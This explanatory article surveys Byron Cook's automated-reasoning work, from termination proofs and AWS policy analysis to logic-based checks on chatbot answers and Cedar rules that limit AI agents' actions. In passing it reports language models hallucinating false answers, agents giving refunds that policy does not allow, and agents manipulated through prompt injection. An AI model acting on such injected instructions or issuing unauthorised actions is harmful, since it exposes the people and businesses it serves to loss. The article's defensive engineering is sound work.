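# Byron Cook's interviews and keynotes on provable correctness for AI

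## Who Byron Cook is and what counts as a proof

Byron Cook is a computer scientist who specializes in automated reasoning, the use of algorithms to search for and check proofs in mathematical logic. He is a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon, where he founded the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. He is also a professor at University College London and a program manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. For most of his career, Cook used proof to find faults in operating systems and cloud services. Since chatbots came into wide use, he has argued that AI needs to be checked with proof too. "The only way to deliver that much-needed trust is through neurosymbolic AI," he told Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*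 (All Things Distributed, 2026). Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, such as language models, with logical tools.

Before Amazon, Cook worked at Microsoft, where he contributed to SLAM and Static Driver Verifier, according to the biography in TU Wien Informatics' *Byron Cook* (2025). Static Driver Verifier checks device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a keyboard, a video card or a network connection. He moved to Amazon in December 2014, according to TWIML's *Byron Cook*, a podcast's short biography. In a 2026 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Cook said that he had written all the research papers and wanted more effect than an "ivory tower" allowed. He talked to people across AWS, listed the top 20 security concerns, picked the four or five where his methods might help, and hired a few friends. All the projects worked, and for two or three years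 he was the bottleneck. Cook said his three posts are "cognitively, the same job" because in each he finds something big that others think impossible, then prototypes enough of it to change their minds.

### Proof, specification and assumption

In *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cook described a proof as a finite argument that keeps to a small set of accepted rules. One such rule is modus ponens, which lets you conclude "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Proofs are appealing because a finite argument can settle infinitely many cases. In an AWS security blog profile on his election to the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, Cook gave the example of Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, which covers every right-angled triangle. Formal verification likewise proves that a program or system satisfies a precisely stated property in every configuration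 it might reach.

Cook's Amazon Science primer, *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning*, contrasts proof with testing. Its example is a one-line function that checks whether x + y equals y + x for two unsigned 32-bit integers. Cook's machine tested 430 million pairs a second, but there are about 18 quintillion, so testing them all would have taken over 1,360 years. He gave up after 48 hours. Anyone who remembers school algebra can see that the two sums are always equal, and an automated reasoning tool applies the same rule in milliseconds.

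Cook called finding a proof "incredibly creative" and checking one "an accounting thing" in Amazon Science's *Automated reasoning at Amazon*, a 2022 conversation with two colleagues. The program that searches for a proof can be large, strange and full of bugs, as long as a small, simple checker accepts the proof it produces.

A proof is always a proof of a particular statement, though, and somebody has to write that statement. It is called the specification, and it defines precisely, usually in logic, what a system must or must not do. Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that getting it right is by far the hardest part of the work. His example was the compliance rule "all data at rest is encrypted". The rule doesn't settle whether a toy cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, or whether data is at rest if it circulates around a network forever and never reaches a disk. Engineers have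 to define "rest" in terms of particular storage media or interfaces, and "encryption" as the output of particular functions, and by then they have revised a very simple rule three or four times. Cook thinks a good specification should define an "envelope", his word for the set of behaviors it allows, and leave programmers free within it rather than fix every detail.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. A proof about a program normally assumes that the microprocessor works. One could prove the microprocessor correct too, but that proof would depend on the laws of physics. "You're only ever raising assurance," Cook said. Kathleen Fisher, who ran a DARPA program on hack-resistant military software and appeared with him, gave the example of CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of correctness. CompCert originally relied on an assumption about its parser that turned out to be false,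 and its developers had to fix it in a later version. For this reason Cook does not expect testing to disappear. A test exercises the compiler, the runtime and the chip along with the source code, while a proof usually covers one layer.

### The ladder of difficulty

On the podcast, Cook arranged questions about programs in a hierarchy of difficulty. At the bottom are questions about programs with conditions but no loops, such as whether a program can ever reach a branch that launches rockets. The condition for entering that branch may combine thousands or millions of true-or-false variables, and the question is whether any assignment of values makes it true. This is the propositional satisfiability problem (SAT). With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all is hopeless well before n reaches 100. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution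 is quick to check but nobody knows a method for finding one that is quick in every case.

SAT solvers work very well in practice. A solver makes quick guesses until it hits a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and records them so that it never searches the same region again. In the cloud, a thousand solvers can share these records. Marijn Heule, a SAT researcher who also works with Amazon, said in the Amazon Science conversation that cloud solvers could do in 100 seconds what solvers on a single processor did in 5,000. SMT solvers extend the method from true-or-false variables to numbers and other data.

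A loop may run any number of times, so a proof can't list every case. This makes the question "can this program ever reach a bad state?" undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The prover has to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. If the invariant rules out the bad state, the proof is done.

Any property containing the word "eventually", such as "this loop eventually ends", is even harder to prove. The prover also needs a ranking function, which assigns each program state a value that falls on every pass through the loop and cannot fall forever.

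Both appear in the loop "while x > 0, subtract 1 from x", where x starts as a whole number, zero or larger. The invariant is x ≥ 0, which holds at the start by assumption. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterward, because the pass happens only if x > 0, so x is at least 1 and x − 1 is at least 0. By induction, the invariant holds after every pass. The ranking function is x. Each pass lowers x by exactly 1, and by the invariant x never drops below 0, so a loop that starts with x = n ends after n passes. When the loop ends, the test x > 0 has failed and x ≥ 0 still holds, so x is 0.

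Neither the invariant nor the falling value is enough alone. A loop that leaves x unchanged preserves x ≥ 0 but never stops. A falling value doesn't prove that a loop ends unless the value has a lower bound. If the test were "while x ≠ 0" and x started at −1, x would fall forever. In this loop the test x > 0 already supplies the bound, so the proof doesn't need the invariant for that. Cook's primer has a loop that does need an invariant, "while x > y, subtract y from x". It ends if y is positive, but with x = 5 and y = 0 it runs forever, so the proof needs the invariant y > 0.

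Checking these arguments is a simpler problem because it involves no loop. To confirm that the invariant still holds after a pass through the loop, a solver looks for a whole number with x ≥ 0, x > 0 and x − 1 < 0, and finds none. Coming up with the invariant and the ranking function is still difficult, and for years, Cook said, the reliable method was to hire someone with a PhD and keep them "chained to their desk".

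The hardest case is concurrency, where several threads of a program run at once and touch the same data. If another thread can add to x while our loop counts down, the ranking argument fails. The standard remedy is rely-guarantee reasoning, which specifies what each thread must guarantee to the others. The proof for the counting thread assumes that no other thread raises x, and the proof for each other thread must show that it never does. The prover can then treat the threads one at a time.

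### Getting round the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program, and Cook's primer gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a function called *terminates* could take any program and always correctly answer "yes" or "no" to whether it stops. We could then write a program h that calls *terminates* on h itself, loops forever if the answer is "yes", and stops if the answer is "no". Either answer would be wrong, so no such function can exist.

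The result means that no tool can accept every program, always finish and always be right. "You have to cut a corner somewhere," Cook told Software Engineering Daily. He still required every answer to be right, but allowed the tool to time out or return "don't know". The engineering problem is to make those outcomes rare enough for the tool's users.

His interest in the question began in a carpool. Cook was working with the team that builds the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and the developer he rode with kept saying that if one thing happened, another should eventually happen. Cook recognized this as the termination problem. Device drivers were a good place to work on it because, by his figure, they caused 85% of operating system crashes in the early 2000s. They were also manageable, with perhaps 60 loops each and fairly simple data structures.

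The result was a tool called Terminator, which Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko presented in 2006 in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*. The paper opens with a bug in a real Windows driver for serial ports. The driver loops until it has read a set number of characters, which it fetches through a second driver. If the second driver reports success but delivers zero characters, the count never rises, the loop never ends, and the computer's serial devices can freeze. In the terms used above, the number of characters still to read looks like a ranking function, but on this path it does not fall.

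Earlier methods looked for one ranking function for a whole program, which is hard to find but easy to check. Terminator instead builds a set of ranking functions, which are easier to find but harder to check. It starts with an empty set and looks for a repeating path that the set does not cover. When it finds one, it tries to build a ranking function for that path alone, adds it to the set, and looks again. If no uncovered path remains, the program terminates. If some path has no ranking function, Terminator reports it as a possible endless loop. The check is harder because it isn't enough to show that one of the functions falls on each single pass. A loop could lower x while raising y, then lower y while raising x, and go on like that forever. Terminator must show that every possible sequence of steps lowers at least one function in the set. The cycle of guessing and checking is not guaranteed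 to finish, which is why Terminator sometimes gives no answer.

Cook and colleagues reported that no earlier automatic tool had handled program fragments of more than 20,000 lines together with pointers and nested loops. Their work did not contradict Turing's theorem, but it disproved the common belief that the theorem made such tools pointless. Cook later applied the method to genetic regulation in blood cells. He described leukemia to AWS as a "termination bug" and estimated that a tool adapted to that field could answer about 95% of the questions biologists put to it.

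### Provable security before chatbots

At AWS, Cook mostly turned to simpler problems. Customers control access to their data with policies, which state who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that when he arrived in 2014, customers loved the flexibility of the policy language but "didn't love not knowing whether or not they got it right". A policy contains no loops and is already close to a logical formula, so questions about it are decidable and suit the fastest solvers.

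Cook gave the fullest early account on July 16, 2018, in a keynote at the Federated Logic Conference in Oxford, a gathering of logicians and computer scientists that meets every four years. According to the notes in High Scalability's *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?*, he described an access policy as one little formula that is all that stands between data and hackers. An internal service named Zelkova translates policies into logic and passes them to SMT solvers. To check whether any outsider can read a company's files, for example, Zelkova can have a solver search for an outside request that the policy permits. If the solver finds one, the company has a concrete example of the flaw in its policy. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request, including those no tester would have thought of.

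A similar tool, Tiros, analyzes virtual networks. Customers build large private networks inside AWS and want to know, for example, whether traffic from the internet can reach a given machine, or whether data passes only through certain countries. Tiros answers such questions using a logical model of how the network's components behave. AWS called this kind of analysis "provable security", which Vogels described in All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) as the "highest level of assurance possible" for things like access policies and network exposure. Customers now know the policy work mainly as IAM Access Analyzer and the network work mainly as VPC Reachability Analyzer.

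In Oxford, Cook repeatedly stressed soundness, which means that whatever the system proves must actually be true. Customers, he said, do not want to hear about 10% more testing. He also made a commercial case. AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018) quotes him as saying, "Proof is an accelerator for adoption." He said customers were moving far larger workloads to AWS because they had no proofs in their own data centers, though this is a vendor's account of its customers' motives. The figures for AWS's internal work are firmer but ambiguous. In 2017 the security team's formal verification projects rose by 76% and the security problems they found before launch rose by 45%, so each project found fewer on average, which could mean better code or easier targets.

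A proof about a policy also leaves a gap that customers noticed. Zelkova reasons about what the policy means, but that doesn't show that AWS's own software interprets it the same way. That software, the policy interpreter, decides whether to allow each request to AWS and runs over a billion times a second. Cook's group eventually proved it correct. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "correct" here means the interpreter agrees with the definition of the policy language that already underlay IAM Access Analyzer. Both proofs now rely on the same definition, but no proof can prevent a customer from asking the wrong question about a policy.

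Proofs about code take more work than proofs about policies, but the amount varies widely. For s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS encryption protocol, the loops are simple enough that tools find the invariants without human help, and by 2018 AWS was rerunning the TLS proofs whenever a programmer checked in a change. Fisher cited seL4 as the opposite extreme, a small operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C and 100,000 lines of proof. For a recent Amazon hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, Cook guessed at roughly one line of proof per line of code. Proofs can also speed up development. In 2022 Cook told Amazon Science that the storage team was deploying code four times as fast because engineers dared to ship designs they would otherwise have held back.

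By then Amazon was explaining the subject to a general audience. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at AWS, discussed it in a keynote at the company's re:Invent conference in 2021. The following March, Vogels published his first interview with Cook, *Curious about automated reasoning* (2022), on All Things Distributed. Vogels presented automated reasoning as a technology that had moved out of research labs and was catching misconfigurations that expose customer data. He and Cook discussed how it works and why proving differs from testing.

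Cook had been more guarded in the AWS profile, where he said the tools were "either difficult to use or weak" and automated reasoning was not yet an industrial standard. AWS dealt with this by giving customers only the fully automatic tools and keeping the ones that need expert hints for its own scientists. There were never many such experts to hire, and Cook puts the number of specialists worldwide at about 3,000.

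## Hallucination and the checking of chatbot answers, 2024 to 2025

After chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, boards and executives wanted a plan for generative AI, Cook told The Cognitive Revolution. AWS customers soon began asking him whether a chatbot's answers were correct. Cook thought many of his group's existing techniques would carry over. He said a policy based on the US Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives some workers a right to unpaid leave, is "very similar" to a policy on who may open a file in the cloud.

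AWS announced a preview of Automated Reasoning checks at re:Invent in December 2024. The feature tests a language model's answers against rules written in logic. It is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications that companies build on language models. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* described the feature as a way to "mathematically validate" answers and catch hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The experts in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* warned that it would not catch them all.

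Cook discussed the feature on the TWIML podcast in December 2024. In February 2025 he told Belle Lin of The Wall Street Journal, "We will never one hundred percent solve this." He called the problem "undecidable", according to Lin's article, which JL (2025) reposted as *Can "Automated Reasoning" Reduce, If Not Stop, AI Hallucinations?* Undecidability explains only part of the shortfall, because a tool can answer "don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. If the checks approve a false statement, the more likely cause is a mistake in translating English into logic.

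Lin's article also made clear that the feature treats the policies a customer supplies, such as a handbook on employee benefits, as true. It cannot check whether they are. Amazon's illustration, which Crouse (2025) repeated in *Amazon's Mitigating AI Hallucinations Through This Mathematical Method*, is that if cats are mammals and mammals live on land, then cats live on land. Because whales are also mammals, the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that whales live on land.

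Matt Wood of the consulting firm PwC told the Journal that PwC used the checks for drug companies, whose advertising has to follow regulations that chatbot-written advertisements might break. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought the tool was more limited where nobody can state the rules clearly, and advised companies to use it alongside other methods. Cook expected later versions to add retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents to use in its answers.

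Two other appearances that year dealt more with his field than with the product. In ITWeb's *The science of being certain* (2025), Cook said that explaining his work to people outside technology had once been hard but was now "quite easy", because they had seen wrong answers for themselves. But he told the Journal that Amazon had hired hundreds of specialists, and he worried that the new demand would leave universities without people to teach the subject. SiliconANGLE's *Byron Cook, AWS* (2025), an interview for its program theCUBE, mentioned that AWS was giving PhD researchers around the world access to large-scale cloud computing, which helps with experiments but doesn't replace teachers.

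### Is hallucination fundamental?

Cook gave his fullest account of hallucination in a September 2025 essay for Fortune, *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*. He opens by calling hallucination "fundamental" to how language models work and also their "greatest asset", because it is how they find links between distant ideas. It becomes a "curse" where the truth matters, as in a question about health care policy or in code that must use another company's software correctly. The danger is greater with an agent, an AI system that takes actions, since it may send money and be unable to get it back. Cook proposes letting the model generate freely and then filtering its output with logic. He cites AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, which avoids false arguments because the theorem prover Lean checks its work.

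"Fundamental" may mean only that nothing in a language model guarantees that its output is true. It could also make the stronger claim that a model inevitably makes something up when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, comes close to testing that claim. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November it was 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

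A nearly fifteenfold range among leading models is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. The difference doesn't come from how much the models know. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't answer correctly, it had usually guessed rather than declined. How often a model guesses seems to depend heavily on its developer's choices. The weaker claim still stands, because even the best rate is above zero.

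The figures also cast some doubt on "greatest asset". Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guessed, yet Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that it took first place in the firm's overall ranking when it came out, with the top score in a test of scientific work, among others. If guessing and finding new connections were the same ability, it should have done badly on those tests. Its low rate didn't come from refusing nearly everything. Its net score on the recall benchmark was 54. If that is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Carbon was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%.

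Besides recalling facts wrongly, a chatbot may reason badly even with the whole policy in front of it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS research paper on the checks by An, Bayless and colleagues including Cook, gives an example. A park charges $50, less in the low season, with a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a 10% tax, and credits that visitors can buy for less than their face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot wrongly says no. A solver found that a senior who buys $15 of credits for $9 gets in for $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer, which looks right because the visit costs $35.75 without credits.

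Cook did not claim that logic suits every subject. He wrote in Fortune that he would distrust axioms for what makes a song or poem good, or a mathematical proof that a home furnace will never break. He recommends starting with areas that already have written rules, such as tax law, personnel policy and the correct use of a software library.

### From a written policy to a verdict

On The Cognitive Revolution, Cook explained how the checks work. As an invented example, suppose a company handbook contains this rule: "Employees may take family leave if they have worked here for at least 12 months and give at least 30 days' notice."

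A language model first translates the rule into logic. It defines the variables *months*, *notice* and *eligible*, and might write:

*if months ≥ 12 and notice ≥ 30, then eligible*

This looks right, but it doesn't cover employees who fail either condition. Readers of the handbook will assume that those employees get no leave, although "if" doesn't imply that in logic.

Few people in a personnel department would spot the gap in the formula, so the tool works out representative corner cases and shows the user what the formula implies for each. One case might be an employee with 8 months' service who gives 40 days' notice. The formula allows either outcome. The user objects, in ordinary English, that both conditions are required, and the language model revises the rule:

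*eligible exactly when months ≥ 12 and notice ≥ 30*

This process continues until the user is satisfied with the results. Cook said it copies the way he has worked throughout his career. A logician and an expert in a field such as aerospace or railway switching would go through examples together until they could find no more mistakes.

The policy is now ready for use. An employee named Dana tells the chatbot that she has worked at the company for 8 months and can give 40 days' notice. It replies, "Yes, you can take leave, because you are giving more than 30 days' notice." The reply is false because it leaves out the first condition.

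To check the answer, the tool has language models translate the exchange several times. Each translation should have the premise *months = 8 and notice = 40* and the conclusion *eligible*. A solver then tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. If Dana had said she had been there "about a year", one translation might have used 12 months and another 11. The tool could then ask her which was right, or look up her start date in a database. Cook calls this "a form of active listening".

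If the translations match, the solver can settle the answer with two searches. It first looks for values that fit the policy and the premise but make the conclusion false. If there are none, the conclusion must be true, and the tool has proved the answer. The solver then looks for values that fit the policy and the premise and make the conclusion true. If there are none, the tool has disproved the answer. In Dana's case the second search finds none, because *eligible* would require 8 to be at least 12. The tool rejects the answer and cites the rule it breaks. The answer "No, you need 12 months' service" would pass.

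Sometimes both searches succeed. If Dana had mentioned only her notice, the answer "yes" would be right for someone with 12 months' service and wrong for someone with 8. An and colleagues' system returns one scenario of each kind, so the chatbot can add the missing condition to its answer. Cook considers this ability to return "I don't know" one of the main attractions of automated reasoning.

### A language model checking a language model

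Cook acknowledged that the checks are meant to catch language models' errors but depend on language models to translate both the policy and the answers. For the policy, he said, a person reviews the corner cases. Nobody can do that for every answer while a customer waits, so the tool translates each answer repeatedly. Cook said his assurance that the translations are right is "relatively high" when they are equivalent, which is "why we're 99%, not 100%".

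The reply is somewhat persuasive, because translating is a narrower job than answering. The translator has to record that Dana said 8 months, and the solver works out what follows. A model that makes mistakes when applying a long chain of rules may still record the facts correctly.

Translations can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose Dana says she has been at the company for 14 months, the first six through a temp agency, and the company counts only time on its own payroll. If every translation uses *months = 14*, the solver produces a valid proof that she is eligible, but from the wrong number of months.

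Repetition helps more when the models make different mistakes. If three models each misread 5% of sentences independently, all three would misread the same sentence about once in 8,000 times. If they always misread the same sentences, the rate would stay at 5% however many models the tool used. Since language models learn from much the same text, the real rate is probably somewhere in between. Repetition also doesn't catch a mistake in the policy, because the solver tests every translation against the same rules.

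### What the 99% figure measures

AWS released the feature to the public in summer 2025 and promised "up to 99% verification accuracy", according to a magazine profile of Cook that the software company Kognitos reposted. That November, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported "soundness" above 99% in the first version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An and colleagues explain the measure and give the full counts in the later version.

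An and colleagues define "soundness" as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, whereas Cook in Oxford stressed soundness as a guarantee. Their data came from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about written documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They kept the correct answers and made faulty ones by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory answers. With a few questions that the documents could not answer, the test set had 377 correct items and 186 others. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy translations that no person had reviewed.

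When all three translations had to agree, the system wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers, or 0.6%, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, leaving 962 (85%) unconfirmed. Its accuracy, as usually defined by the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
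| Checks, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% |
| Checks, single translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier neurosymbolic system | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |

A tool that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the share of correct answers confirmed. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. A person reading an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be right. In this data, 94.4% of approved answers were right, so about one in 18 was wrong.

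That figure would improve with a better chatbot, because a third of the test items were faulty and a good chatbot makes fewer mistakes. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, the checks would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong answer. Assuming the same error rates may be generous, since An and colleagues caution that their altered answers may not resemble the errors that real models make.

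The results in the table also partly answer the circularity objection. With a single translation, the checks did about as well as three language models voting on the answer directly, with slightly fewer wrong approvals and fewer confirmations. Most of the improvement came from requiring agreement, which cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but nearly halved the number of correct answers confirmed. Shared misreadings or mistakes in the unreviewed policies could explain the remaining ten, which had passed a unanimous vote.

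Human review seems to help with both problems. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, it raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of correct answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5%. The policy denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but elsewhere makes an exception for those who were denied boarding. The automatic translation had turned these into contradictory rules, which was one of the faults the review dealt with. The study was small, with 62 test items, and only about a third of them were new to the reviewers' process. Reviewing this one policy took several person-hours. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, far more than most users would want to inspect, although the tool can generate test cases to help.

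The chatbot can revise an unconfirmed answer using the solver's feedback, or pass the question to a person. With reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system approved from 9% to 46%. Most of the rise came from answers that had left out a condition, such as Dana's length of service. Revision was less effective when the models produced different translations, and in those cases An and colleagues found it better to correct the policy.

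The checks take more computation and time than Cook's Fortune essay might suggest. He described automated reasoning tools as "typically inexpensive" because they need none of the heavy computation of language models. That is true of the solver, but each check also calls three language models for the translation, and An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds.

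## The re:Invent 2025 keynote and what proof can guarantee about agents

In late 2025, Cook shifted his focus from chatbots' wrong answers to harmful actions by agents. Pavlus (2025), in *The Hallucination Slayer*, a profile for Fast Company, described the change as one "from errors in word to errors in deed". Cook told Pavlus that an agent might not only lie to him but also "launch rockets when we're not supposed to", his metaphor for any irreversible action.

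Amazon had a commercial reason to want guarantees about agents. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI and Cook's boss, told Pavlus that agents could become the company's "next multibillion-dollar business". The research firm Gartner expected companies to drop more than 40% of their agent projects within two years because of inadequate risk controls.

Cook gave a guest lecture on "Neurosymbolic AI at AWS" for the doctoral school of TU Wien Informatics on November 10. He spoke on the same subject at re:Invent on December 3, as part of Sivasubramanian's keynote.

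### The keynote

Sivasubramanian introduced Cook by describing a problem from AWS's work, according to the automatic transcript by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An early version of the company's coding agent, Kiro CLI, sometimes made up API calls (requests to other software). Sivasubramanian's machine learning scientists had asked the automated reasoning team for help.

Cook asked the audience how much they trusted agents. He said that giving an agent your credit card is like giving it to a teenager. It will get a lot done, but "you might end up owning a pony or a warehouse full of candy". Language models hallucinate and make mistakes when rules are complex, so an agent might misread a policy on ticket returns and give refunds the policy doesn't allow. People can also trick agents with carefully written inputs. Most agent systems enforce their guidelines with statistical methods, such as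 having a second language model judge the first. Cook said this "will never work" where money or human lives are at stake.

Companies that distrust an agent tend to overcompensate by having a person approve every step or by fixing the steps in advance, and they lose the autonomy they wanted. Cook's alternative is the envelope, a set of limits that the company states at the start. The agent is free to act within those limits, and the company gets assurance that it will stay inside them.

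Cook described several ways to combine language models with logic. The simplest is to check the model's output, as Automated Reasoning checks do, and have the model try again if the tool finds a fault. Another is to train the model on proofs that Lean has accepted, since Lean can supply unlimited examples of sound reasoning. This training may improve the model's reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

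A third method checks the answer while the model is still writing it. If a model is asked for the capital of France and starts with the letter B, a verifier running beside it can reject that letter and steer it toward P, for Paris. This works only if somebody has already put the capital of France into the formal rules, so the method suits subjects with a complete set of rules better than open questions.

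Kiro, the programming tool that Amazon launched in summer 2025, asks for a specification before it writes code. Cook's example was a calculator app that must eventually display a clear error message when an error occurs. Kiro turns this requirement into a specification, uses it to guide the language model, and generates tests from it. Cook said automated reasoning could also prove the program correct, but he presented the tests as what customers could use that day. Proving this requirement isn't easy, because properties involving "eventually" are among the harder ones to prove and somebody still has to define "clear".

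To catch invented API calls, Cook proposed keeping a formal model of the APIs and checking each generated program against it. AWS changes its services faster than developers can retrain language models, but it can update a formal model whenever a service changes.

### How a Cedar rule blocks an action

The keynote's main product for agents was AgentCore Policy. AWS had released a preview the day before (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made the full release in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

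Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, a gateway intercepts the request and checks it against rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access policies. Customers can write a rule in English and have the system translate it into Cedar. In Cook's example, an agent may read production data and run diagnostics to find a fault, but a rule blocks it from changing anything in the production account.

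AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* works through a refund tool. Only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. Without its technical labels, the Cedar rule is:

*permit a refund when username = "John" and amount < 500*

Suppose the company adds a second rule:

*forbid a refund when method = "gift card"*

| Request | Does a permit match? | Does a forbid match? | Decision |
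|---|---|---|---|
| John, $300 to a bank card | Yes | No | Allow |
| John, $700 to a bank card | No | No | Deny |
| Mary, $300 to a bank card | No | No | Deny |
| John, $300 to a gift card | Yes | Yes | Deny |

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" always overrides a matching "permit". Adding a "forbid" can therefore only reduce the set of allowed requests, so a security team can add one without first reading everybody else's rules.

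AWS's example also contains a small mistake. The requirement allows a refund of exactly $500, but the rule permits only amounts "less than 500", so it blocks that refund. This error is on the safe side, but Cedar strictly enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong.

Checking an action is easier than checking a chatbot's answer. Dana's question about family leave was a sentence, so language models had to translate it before a solver could use it. A refund request already has the amount and username in labeled fields, and no language model is involved in the decision. A model may mistranslate the English rule into Cedar, but a person can review that translation once, before anyone relies on it. The rule also sits outside the agent's code, which AWS says lowers the risk of someone bypassing it by manipulating the agent. Even if someone persuades the agent to request a $700 refund, the rule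 blocks it.

When Cedar blocks a request, it only works out whether a formula is true for one set of values, which is not a proof. To allow proofs about the rules themselves, AWS has defined their meaning in Lean and offers an analysis that covers every request a set of rules could receive. A company could use this to confirm that none of its rules, alone or together, lets an agent alter production. In December 2026 Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, described a related effort called AWS Greenlight. It uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026). Schmidt's reason was that attacks now unfold in seconds, as Knight (2026) reported in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*. That supports Cook's complaint about having people approve every step,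 because nobody can review a request that fast.

Some of the benefit may come from precise rules rather than from proof. Pavlus found that competitors such as PromptQL don't use formal logic, but they still have a language model translate business processes into an internal language that people can audit. A fixed rule at the gateway would stop John's $700 refund even if nobody had proved a theorem about it. Proof matters more when a company has hundreds of rules and can't foresee how they will interact.

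The gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the refund system escapes the rule. A rule can also test only the information in the request. A $300 refund based on a false story satisfies the rule above, although Pavlus wrote that AgentCore Policy would stop agents from issuing refunds on fraudulent requests. Something else has to detect the lie and record it in a field that a rule can test. AWS has since added filters to the gateway for sensitive data and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says only that the filters help detect such attacks, which is a weaker assurance than a Cedar rule gives.

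### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The refund rule would also let John's agent issue ten refunds of $400 each, because standard Cedar rules consider only the current request, as AWS explains. In the keynote, Cook used temporal logic, which deals with the order of events, to express the rule that a system must encrypt data before storing it. AWS brought similar rules to agents in August 2026 with a language called Dogwood. According to InfoQ (2026), the system checks the record of past events to see whether the condition holds, then passes the result to Cedar as an extra field in the request.

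AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to $3,000. If an agent tries to send $1,000 three times in that period, the first two transfers go through and the third fails. Another rule permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour, so the gateway blocks a payment if the agent hallucinates the account number.

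These rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ describes three $2,000 transfers requested at the same time. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, all three pass because none has finished when the system checks the others. The rule has to count requested transfers instead. This is the concurrency problem at the top of Cook's ladder of difficulty.

The totals also cover only a single session. The caller supplies the session's identifier and can reset the total by starting a new session. The limit therefore assumes that the caller cooperates, and AWS warns that it is "not a security control against a determined caller".

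### Chosen properties and remaining assumptions

Cook talked about such assumptions at length on The Cognitive Revolution, in an interview with Kathleen Fisher recorded the week after re:Invent. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked how many small proofs add up to a guarantee that a program does what it should and nothing else. Cook replied that nobody proves everything about a system, and that engineers choose the properties that matter to them, for example that the system never writes passwords to a log or that certain data never leaves a region.

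Cook offered a thought experiment in which a magical tool correctly answers any question about your program. Even if you ask 5,000 questions and like all the answers, the answer to the next one might reveal something you dislike, because there is no end to the questions you could ask.

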